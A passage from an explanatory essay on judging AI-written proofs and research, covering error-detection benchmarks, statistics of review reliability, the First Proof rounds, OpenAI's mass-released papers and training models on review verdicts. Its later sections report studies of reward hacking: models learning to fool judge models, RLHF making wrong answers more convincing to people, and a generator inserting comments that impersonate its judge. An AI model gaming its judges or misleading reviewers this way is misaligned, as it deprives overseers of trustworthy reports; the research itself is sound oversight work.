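| Citations | 46.7% | 18.2% | 53.3% | 57.8% |
| Numbers | 80.0% | 79.5% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 91.1% |
| General | 82.2% | 72.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| All | 70.6% | 61.3% | 76.7% | 81.1% |

Skepthical has to fetch and read the cited papers, which helped in astrophysics but not in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could also fetch papers, but its astrophysics logs show that it never did. Changing its instructions from one sentence to the long version raised its catch rate by more than 30 percentage points in both fields. A reliability measurement therefore applies to the combination of a model, its instructions and its tools.

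Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of flags on untouched copies that were clearly wrong, which was below 10% for most systems. This differs from the false rejection rate, which is the share of valid papers rejected. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 untouched astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only about three of the flags were judged clearly false. Some of the others may be real mistakes in the original papers. An administrator who rejected every paper with a flag would probably reject nearly all of them.

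Mathematical flags were the least reliable. In the evaluation, 30% of them were judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags. An administrator who had a proof reviewed would receive mostly mathematical flags. However, Skepthical's own mathematics module classified which mathematical flags were false, so its mistakes could affect these figures.

Both fields lie outside pure mathematics and the papers had at most 20 pages, so the study doesn't show how these systems would do on a 200-step proof.

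#### Errors that are there to find

A low catch rate could mean the planted errors are impossible to detect. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, addressed this by leaving evidence against each error in the manuscript. If he changed a speed-up from 2.25 to 2.5 in the abstract, the results section still gave 2.25. Two open-weight models caught 12.1% of 145 such errors in machine learning submissions. A one-sentence instruction to check the paper's claims against its results raised the catch rate to 22.2%.

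Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large are well behind current models, so the low rates are weak evidence about the best reviewers available now. The more lasting lesson is that a reviewer can write a full, fluent report without comparing the abstract with the results. About half the reviews written from text alone described figures that the models had never received.

Testers also have to confirm that each planted error is a real error, or a reviewer may lose points for failing to report a harmless change. *FLAWS* (2025) had models insert errors into papers, then filtered out unsuitable errors. Outside machine learning, 7% of GPT-5's errors passed the filter, compared with 32% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In *Tampered ML* (2026), people first choose the sounder of two experiment designs, then learn which one contains the planted flaw and rate the flaw as valid, ambiguous or invalid.

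### How planted errors differ from real ones

Testers usually plant an error by changing one passage and leaving the rest alone. Suppose a tester changes "at most" to "at least" in step 40 of a sound proof. Steps 41 to 200 still rely on the original version, so a checker can find the error by noticing the conflict. An author who made the same mistake would have built the later steps on it, so they would be consistent with it. A tester can make the planted error more realistic by rewriting the later steps to match.

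The mix of errors also differs from that in real papers. Litvak sampled evenly across categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. He suggests estimating this from the errors that reviewers find. If a system catches 10% of the errors in a category and reports three in real papers, there are probably about 30. But if it catches none, as with the seven omissions, it will report none, and the method can't distinguish zero errors from thousands.

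Training on reviewers' approval makes the mismatch worse. For the made-up reviewer from earlier, training cut the real catch rate from 50% to 18%, but the reviewer would still score 50% on a test with equal numbers of sign errors and misapplied theorems.

A model trying to deceive the reviewer could choose its errors even more carefully. To test for this, the administrator could ask a strong model to write faulty proofs designed to get past the procedure, and keep the ones that succeed. The catch rate on these proofs would be a better guide to how well the procedure catches deliberate errors than the catch rate on a random set, though a more capable model might find errors that this one didn't.

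Errors that authors later corrected are not artificial, but a collection of them leaves out any errors the field has overlooked.

### Solutions whose flaws experts have marked

A reviewer can reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. To detect this, a tester needs to know what the flaw is and where it occurs, as well as the correct verdict.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five groups of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its errors. Some errors are natural mistakes by language models, and others were written on purpose by people or models. In the law, surgery and Lojban sets, experts judged every sentence.

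The marks allow two scores, one for telling correct solutions from flawed ones and one for naming the flaw. On graduate-level science questions, several models were about equally good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but GPT-4o was worse than the others at naming the flaw. On the medical questions, the best model named the flaw in 80.4% of flawed solutions, compared with 34.4% for one clinician working alone.

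The second score can help identify reviewers that raise false alarms. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80 of 100 invalid proofs but names the real flaw in only 50. It missed the flaw in the other 50, yet still rejected 30 of them (60%) for mistaken reasons. It may well reject valid proofs at a similar rate, even though its 80% catch rate looks respectable.

One programming test resembles the administrator's problem of a true theorem with a bad proof. The models read arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model explained what was wrong in 40.1% of cases, and human experts did so in 26.4%. Recchia and colleagues note that the experts often disagreed with one another, so the scores may be low partly because of problems with the answer key.

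The location of a known flaw can be ambiguous, so a checker that disagrees with the marked location is not always wrong. When the researchers gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed version of each science solution and asked it to locate the first error, it agreed with the people who had written the flaws 78.5% of the time.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. The solutions are also short by the administrator's standards, at 13 sentences each in the law set and 11 in the surgery set. The sets are useful for oversight research mainly because a tester can make a weak model the judge and see whether a debate leads it to the marked flaw or to a persuasive but made-up one.

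### Testing at several gaps in ability

A procedure that works when the author is slightly more capable than the judge may fail when the difference is large. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how debate accuracy changes with the abilities of the judge and the debaters. Two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds before a model judge that couldn't see the source text. The test used 20 questions from each of four datasets.

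They gave the judges and debaters *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. If the judge's rating is J and the debaters' is D, the judge's expected chance of choosing the right answer is

1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

A judge has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when rated 400 points lower. These ratings measure skill at the debate task. The researchers measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

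On three of the four datasets, models with greater general ability were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth, neither the judge's ability nor the debater's made much difference. The main pattern fits Khan and colleagues' finding that judges did not become less accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model supervised a stronger one, which then supervised a still stronger one. For a final model 400 Arena points above the starting judge, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% even with the best number of intermediate steps, while a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time.

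That estimate is an extrapolation, because the ratings of the models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was 400 points apart. Each dataset also had only 20 questions. The estimate doesn't establish that debate fails at a 400-point gap, but it gives the administrator a reason to test a procedure with weak, medium and strong author models, and check for a decline before trusting it with the strongest. A human judge has no Arena rating, but the administrator can still detect such a decline by ordering the author models by strength.

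### What a clean record proves

Suppose the administrator's procedure catches all 60 errors in a test. If its true miss rate were *r*, and it missed errors independently, the chance of a perfect score would be (1 − *r*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 4.9%. So even after a perfect score, the administrator can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 5% at the 95% confidence level. After a perfect score on a larger test, the upper limit on the miss rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of errors.

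| Planted errors in the test | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | After one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

The limit applies only to the kinds of error in the test. A test made up of 60 sign errors doesn't measure how often the procedure misses misapplied theorems. If the test instead has 15 errors of each of four kinds, a procedure that catches all 60 could still miss up to 18% of any one kind.

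Sixty errors spread over six proofs also provide less evidence about a checker than sixty errors in separate proofs, because the checker's results on errors in the same proof aren't independent. If it happens to understand those six proofs well, it will catch most of their errors.

The same arithmetic applies to false rejections. If the procedure accepts all of 20 valid proofs, it could still reject nearly 14% of such proofs in the long run. These calculations also assume that the administrator chose the procedure before the test. If someone tries 30 sets of instructions on the same 60 errors and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck.

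### When several reviewers agree

Agreement between two reviewers is easy to measure even when the correct answers are unknown, but it does not establish that either reviewer is right, because reviewers who share blind spots can make the same mistakes.

The useful number is the second reviewer's catch rate on the errors that the first one missed. If each reviewer misses 20 of 100 errors, and 16 of those are the same errors, the second reviewer catches 80% of all the errors but only 4 of the 20 (20%) that the first missed.

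Litvak's results allow a rough check of whether different systems miss errors independently. If the 11 systems on his leaderboard had done so at their measured rates, only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped all of them, but 7 in 100 did. Some entries were versions of the same model, and some errors were harder for every system. Combining different systems still helped a lot, since the best one alone missed 29 errors, while running the same model three times found no additional errors.

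Adding a model to weigh the reviews may not help either. Alharbi gave a model the manuscript and two model-written reviews and had it act as editor. Its decisions matched the conference's decisions 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average review score of at least 6.

Human reviewers may not be independent of the models. Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning whom the conference had forbidden to use language models said they had used one anyway. If the administrator's specialist asks the same model that already approved the proof, the two approvals are not fully independent. The administrator should get the specialist's view before showing them the model's.

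### A test the administrator could run

With a few specialists' help, the foundation could learn a fair amount from 60 proofs.

1. Fix the models, instructions, number of runs and rejection rule before the test. If the rule needs a threshold, set it on other proofs, as Nie and colleagues did in their more realistic test.
2. Ask specialists for 60 proofs that they have already checked, from the foundation's own field and about as long as its submissions. They should be too recent for the models to have seen in training.
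3. Make a faulty copy of each, with one serious error per copy. Use 15 misapplied theorems, 15 missing cases, 15 unjustified assumptions and 15 wrong calculations. Rewrite the later steps to fit the error, and have a specialist confirm that it breaks the proof. This takes less time than a full review because the specialist knows where to look.
4. Mix the copies with ordinary submissions so that human judges don't know which are tests. Each judge should see only one version of a proof.
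5. Count an error as caught only if the review rejects the proof and identifies that error. Record separately how many untouched proofs the procedure rejects.
6. Report each kind of error with its limit. If the procedure misses 9 of the 60, its miss rate on such errors could be as high as about 25%. If it misses 3 of the 15 misapplied theorems, the limit for that kind is about 44%.
7. Before adding a second reviewer, measure how many of the first one's misses it catches, and how many more valid proofs the pair rejects.
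8. Have specialists read a random sample of the real submissions that the procedure accepted. No other part of the test measures the errors that authors actually make and the procedure lets through. If 20 such proofs turn out to be sound, up to about 14% of accepted proofs could still be invalid.
9. Repeat the test when the reviewing model or the authors' models change, and add any real errors that the procedure has missed.

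## Deciding what to accept when expert time is short

Even a foundation that knows how reliable its review procedure is can receive more proofs than its specialists can read. In the earlier example, 431 of 1,000 submissions passed an automated search for errors, and only 19 of those were valid. Mathematicians faced this problem several times in 2026, first with ten short proofs and by October with hundreds of manuscripts.

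### First Proof

In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten problems that they had solved in their own research but not published. Each had a proof of about five pages or less. They encrypted their answers for a week so that anyone could try the problems first.

They also tried Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro themselves. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only the ninth and tenth were correct. On the sixth, however, ChatGPT gave a correct partial result with an acknowledgment that it couldn't solve the problem, while Gemini gave a purported solution whose proof became vague near the end.

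Finding some of the errors required the people who had set the problems. On the eighth problem, Mohammed Abouzaid knew early that the proof had to have a gap, because it moved the corners and edges of a surface into standard positions without checking that the moves were compatible. He had to read carefully to find where one version went wrong, which was in assuming that the edges and corners had surrounding regions that didn't overlap, although every edge ends at a corner. An administrator could confirm that error with a drawing, but probably wouldn't have found it.

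OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. For some problems, its staff had chosen the best of several attempts, and for some they had asked the model to expand a proof after experts commented on it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six of the ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, despite this human involvement, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to at least five. The company had changed its mind about the second problem after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

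#### What thirty referees did

For a second round in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) recruited 30 specialists to review 39 proofs from four AI systems. At least two referees read each proof and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection.

Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to call a revision minor if a mathematician who knew the field could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to review the fix. Seven of the ten problems received at least one proof that needed at most minor revisions.

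The referees often found that a proof contained great detail on routine parts and too little on the hardest step. In some proofs, a key claim was justified by "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the result. An administrator can look for such passages without understanding them, and they are a good place for a specialist to spend the first hour.

Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, called grading an AI-written solution "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The referees met for two days, while ordinary review of a proof takes half a year or more. If all 30 referees worked both days, each proof, limited to 12 pages, took about a day and a half of expert time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems, produced all ten of its proofs for $117.

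#### Penalizing wrong answers

The third round, in October, gave negative scores for wrong answers so that systems had a reason to submit nothing when unsure. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a missing answer scored zero. If every right answer earned 1 and every wrong one −1, submitting a proof would raise a system's expected score only if the proof was more likely right than wrong.

Siege, a system that Anthropic built around Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege got three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right. So Siege's answers were no more reliable than Astra's, even though Siege withheld half of them, but five proofs are too few to conclude much.

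The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine, but First Proof (2026) reports that about a third of its answers got negative scores for exposition. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Liam Price, who had prompted the Erdős proof in April, among ProofCouncil's developers.

A proof from a leading model was therefore much more likely to be right in October than in February. But the organizers chose problems that people had already solved in a few pages. The administrator can't assume the same success rate for open problems, some of which may have no short proof.

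### Hundreds of papers at once

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI released in August in a 249-page paper, each with a formal proof. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used other mathematicians' recent ideas without properly citing them. A foundation that rewards originality has to check attribution separately, because Lean doesn't check where a proof's ideas came from.

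On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

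About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of the sign error mentioned earlier and revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify which assumptions and earlier results a proof needed. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, but Infobae, relaying Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

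These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, since hardly anyone could have read the other 705 by then. The list of abstracts alone ran to about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and Infobae reports that he found only seven relevant and only one formally verified.

Opinions of the writing varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before.

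Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help a reviewer judge the successes. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 proofs, and a checker passes all the valid ones and 5% of the invalid ones.

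| Valid proofs among the 4,000 | Invalid proofs that pass | Share of passing proofs that are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 180 | 31% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 4.8% |

A reader who sees only the proofs that passed can't tell which row applies.

### A proof that its reviewers do not claim to understand

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, "exists" in the mathematical sense, which is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. According to the announcement, which the physics blogger Peter Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the models wrote the proof by 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October.

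OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross instead of publishing it. The committee said it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing anything, according to Hindustan Times. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that mathematicians formed in September, called for immediate release.

On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that its members had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. That check is a reasonable basis for accepting the formal theorem, but not the written argument, which may differ from the code, as happened with Navier–Stokes.

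The committee's verdict also depends on what the official problem requires. Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that this kind of existence proof doesn't count unless the author also establishes certain properties of the theory. Someone can accept every line of the Lean code and still share that objection. The disagreement is about whether the formal theorem meets one condition in a published document, so a foundation could ask a specialist that one question.

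OpenAI's announcement made claims beyond Yang–Mills, mentioning quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and a "unified completion of the Standard Model". The committee released the remaining materials after about a month, citing the controversy over its secrecy. Woit describes its assessments of these further claims in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* as highly incomplete. He is hostile to the project, but even on a friendlier reading, the announcement contains several claims with different evidence, and each needs to be judged separately.

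### When the result is not a theorem

In a comment under the same post, Woit points out that mathematicians at least know a badly written paper may contain something worth finding if it has passed a Lean check. Readers have much less reason to start on a physics paper with no such check.

Empirical research has the same problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished questions from machine learning research to work on. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally posed the questions rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result.

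Two papers are a very small sample, but the reviewers had already studied the same questions. An administrator will seldom find such a reviewer for a new research paper. Working code and completed experiments weren't enough to satisfy these reviewers, so a foundation shouldn't accept an empirical paper just because its code runs.

### Who should pay for the checking

If each of the 722 manuscripts took as long to review as a proof in First Proof's second round, reviewing them all would take about 1,100 days of expert time, or roughly five working years. The true figure is probably higher, because First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages.

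Many mathematicians think that whoever produces the work should do more of this checking. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that releasing over 700 files at once was a display of power, not scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. Henry Cohn's *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (September 2026) takes its title from software, where technical debt is the work that a quick release leaves for later. The work left by an unchecked proof may fall on people who had no say in its release.

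There's also a good case for early release. OpenAI corrected its verdict on the second First Proof problem only because outsiders could read the attempt. The company says it wants its results to speed up mathematics, and a correct proof can't help anyone while it is kept private. Within hours of the Yang–Mills Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of it.

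The Yang–Mills committee said it kept the proof secret because it had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. A commenter on Woit's blog replied that OpenAI had already publicized the claim, so withholding the proof only kept others from challenging it. This objection seems right. The committee's defense would have been much stronger if OpenAI had stayed silent until the review was over.

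Authors can release work early and still take on much of the burden of checking it. They can label each result with the checks it has passed, list the results it depends on, and pay for specialists' time. First Proof is a model for these payments. It took unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI and gave each referee modest research funding, but it chose the referees itself and didn't tell them which system had written each proof.

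A foundation could ask for a deposit that covers the cost of review and return it if the proof is valid. Suppose a review costs $1,500. An author whose proofs are valid 90% of the time would lose $150 per submission on average, while one who sends in unchecked proofs that are valid 2% of the time would lose $1,470. But a deposit could keep out people with little money, so a limit on submissions per person may be fairer.

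### Asking people to explain what they accept

Bodkin and colleagues address a related problem inside AI companies, where people may approve AI-written research that nobody there understands. They propose *comprehension audits*, which test whether the people responsible for the research understand it, rather than testing the research itself.

An independent auditor selects a *contribution*, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. The people responsible then explain it at a meeting without help from AI, much like students defending a thesis. Every key aspect must be adequately understood by at least one of them.

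| What the contributors explain | Depth required |
|---|---|
| Design, how the implementation behaves, and how they did the work | Thorough |
| Main findings and the analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| What happens inside the model and why it behaves as it does | No more than is usual in the industry |

If they fail, they must stop developing the contribution until they have fixed the problem, and nothing that depends on it can be released before then. After repeated failures, the company suspends the unit's permission to release its work and withdraws affected releases. The contributors can appeal.

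Nobody has yet shown that such audits reduce errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully. In their own data, from open-source AI projects, code output rose while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. These data support their account of the problem more than they support the remedy.

The audits also don't establish that a result is true. A team can understand a flawed argument, and the Yang–Mills theorem may be true even if nobody can explain the proof. Understanding matters more when people have to use a result, because they need to notice when its conditions don't hold and know what else fails if one lemma is wrong.

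Before sending a proof to a specialist, the administrator could hold a smaller version of the audit by asking the submitter to explain, without AI, what the theorem says, where the hardest step is and which outside results that step needs. A bad answer doesn't show that the proof is wrong, and Price might have answered badly about a proof that contained a good idea. But if the submitter can't answer, the foundation's specialist will have to find the hardest step alone, which makes the review more expensive.

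### Four verdicts

The administrator should write down the exact claim and what the foundation will do if it accepts the claim, and then give one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence required | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | A Lean proof whose statement a specialist has confirmed, or full readings by two specialists who worked separately | The foundation pays the prize, and others can rely on the claim |
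| Accept provisionally | A complete review with no serious objection left open, by a procedure whose error rate suits the stakes | The foundation lists the result with a label that says what nobody has checked |
| Send a named step to a specialist | A precise question that the administrator and the models could not settle | The proof waits for the answer |
| Hold | A confirmed error without a reviewed repair, an argument nobody can follow, or more open questions than the specialists can answer | The author gets the reasons and may resubmit |

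**Accept** applies only to the claim the evidence covers. The administrator could accept the formal Yang–Mills theorem, ask a specialist whether it meets the official condition, and hold the claim about the Standard Model. Lean can't replace the readings of an empirical paper, and at least one reader should know the research question well enough to say whether the experiment answers it.

A provisional acceptance needs an end date, or people will gradually treat it as final. It also needs a list of the results that depend on it, so the foundation can trace a mistake like OpenAI's sign error to every paper it affects. Anyone who uses a provisional result in another proof should label that proof provisional too.

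When sending a step to a specialist, the administrator should attach the definitions and ask about one thing, such as "Does the theorem cited in step 112 apply to groups that are not linear?" If such a question takes an hour and a full reading takes a day and a half, a specialist can answer about 12 questions in the time it takes to read the whole proof. But a specialist who approves three steps of a 200-step proof hasn't approved the other 197, so favorable answers usually justify provisional but not full acceptance.

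First Proof's rule for minor revisions is also useful when the specialist finds an error. If the specialist is sure that any competent person in the field could fix the error and that nobody would need to review the fix, the author can correct it and the proof keeps its place in the process. Otherwise, the administrator holds the proof until someone has reviewed the fix.

The administrator can hold a proof without declaring it false, since the author may be able to repair it, as with the 11 preprints that OSVerify examined. The administrator should therefore tell the author what would change the verdict, such as supplying a missing source, repairing a lemma or providing a readable version. Otherwise, valid work can stay on hold indefinitely, and the foundation's records won't show that it was wrongly rejected.

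### How the stakes change the verdict

The right verdict also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *q* be the chance that a proof is invalid, *H* the harm from accepting an invalid proof and *D* the harm from delaying a valid one. If the foundation can't afford any more review, accepting the proof is better than holding it when

*qH* < (1 − *q*)*D*, or equivalently *q* < *D* / (*D* + *H*).

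Listing a result on a website with a warning does little harm if the result is wrong, so *H* may be only a few times *D*. *H* is much larger if a hospital or a software company will rely on the result immediately.

The administrator needs an estimate of *q* to use this rule, and can get one from the random sample of accepted proofs described earlier. The table shows how many of those proofs specialists would have to read, and find all of them sound, for the administrator to be 95% confident that *q* is below the limit.

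| *H* compared with *D* | Highest acceptable *q* | Accepted proofs that must all turn out sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as large | 16.7% | 17 |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 62 |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 302 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

At a day and a half per proof, the first row takes about 26 days of expert time and the second takes 93. A foundation could perhaps pay for either, but the last row would take 4,500 days. For high-stakes claims, it's therefore much cheaper to have specialists read the particular proof in full, or to pay for a Lean version and have a specialist check the statement, than to establish that the general procedure is reliable enough. The sample also has to resemble the new proof, because 62 sound proofs in graph theory are little evidence that a proof in quantum field theory is sound.

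The foundation can use the same figures to decide whether to pay for another review. Suppose *q* is 10%, accepting an invalid proof would cost the foundation $50,000, and a specialist who charges $1,500 would catch 80% of invalid proofs. The review would prevent an average loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $4,000, so it is worth the fee. If the foundation would lose only a $5,000 prize and could recover half of it, the expected saving falls to $200 and provisional acceptance makes more sense.

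The administrator can often lower the stakes instead of gathering more evidence. A foundation can announce the result now and pay the prize after a year, or pay a tenth of it immediately. A company can run AI-written code in a test system before it touches customers' data. Such limits help most when the harm is reversible and someone is likely to notice the error while they are in place. They help much less with a safety analysis of a rare accident, because a year without an accident is likely whether the analysis is right or wrong.

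## Using the verdicts to train models

The foundation's records show which proofs passed its review. A company could use those verdicts in *reinforcement learning* to improve the model that wrote the proofs. The model makes many attempts, the review gives each one a score (the *reward*), and training makes the model more likely to write whatever scored well.

A mistake in the review does much more harm when the verdicts are used to train a model. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are valid. The review accepts all the valid ones and 45 of the 900 invalid ones, so its false acceptance rate is 5%. Those 45 all cite a real theorem that doesn't quite apply, a mistake the review never catches. The company then trains a new model to imitate the 145 accepted proofs. If the new model imitates them perfectly, 31% of its proofs will contain this mistake, up from 4.5%, and the review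 will accept every one of them. With no change to the review, its false acceptance rate will have risen from 5% to 100%.

Real training changes the model more gradually, but in the same direction. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task better. The company would see the acceptance rate rise from 14.5% to 100% and could easily mistake reward hacking for progress.

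Wang (2026) measured this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using very small models and grade-school math problems. The reward came from a judge model that saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a model with half a billion parameters.

| Judge | False acceptance rate before training | Late in training | Accuracy on new problems before | After 150 steps |
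|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 33% | 2% |

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent. In one that the strongest judge accepted, a larger model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41. Judges that started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be less badly fooled by the end, but training made every judge worse.

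### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the early evidence about people. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward imitates human ratings. The reviewers in the study were experienced readers and programmers. They had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, which they could consult, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run.

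| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | False acceptance rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, a model trained on human judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, a model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were correct hardly more often than before. On the stories, the trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, even though training had rewarded passing only two other, simple tests. Reviewers spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes.

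Faults in the experiment make these numbers hard to interpret. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

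Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, although accuracy then stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the tests with human reviewers or retrain on the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on approval can encourage misleading answers, but think the original study probably exaggerates how much.

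The administrator resembles the faulty reward model in one way, since someone who can't follow a proof can judge only how convincing it sounds. But the model being trained in that experiment usually couldn't find the right answer either. A model that can solve the problem may win approval more easily by being right. A model is most likely to learn to mislead on problems that are too hard for both it and the judge.

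### Training two models to debate

Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train models, but most later experiments used it only to help a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an early success at training, using questions about stories. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether debate can keep a model from hacking its judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdict is the reward.

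One model, about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played two roles. As the generator, it solved a competition mathematics problem. As the critic, it read the solution and argued against it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout training, then judged eight times whether the generator's final answer was right. If six of the eight verdicts favored the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

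Kenton and colleagues hid the correct answers from the judge and used them only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they also trained one version of the generator without a critic and another with the correct answers as the reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
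| Correct answer | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with correct answers. The gain was only two percentage points, based on four training runs with debate and three without. More usefully, accuracy didn't fall with further training. This matters because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so doesn't know when to stop.

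The researchers also tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the hidden answers. Without a critic, the match worsened steadily. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer, and the generator didn't learn to insert these comments.

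Slower training may be a simpler explanation for part of the delay. To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues made each training update a quarter of the usual size and used only about half of each batch to train the generator. This could postpone reward hacking even if the critic did nothing, but it doesn't easily explain the higher peak.

In another test, the generator was told to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training soon taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because right answers won more often. A model that had learned during training to deceive might be much harder to correct than one following a single instruction.

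### What a word limit costs

The critic also learned to hack the judge, which favored long critiques. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write, in a post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy then collapsed. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. All three limits gave similar results.

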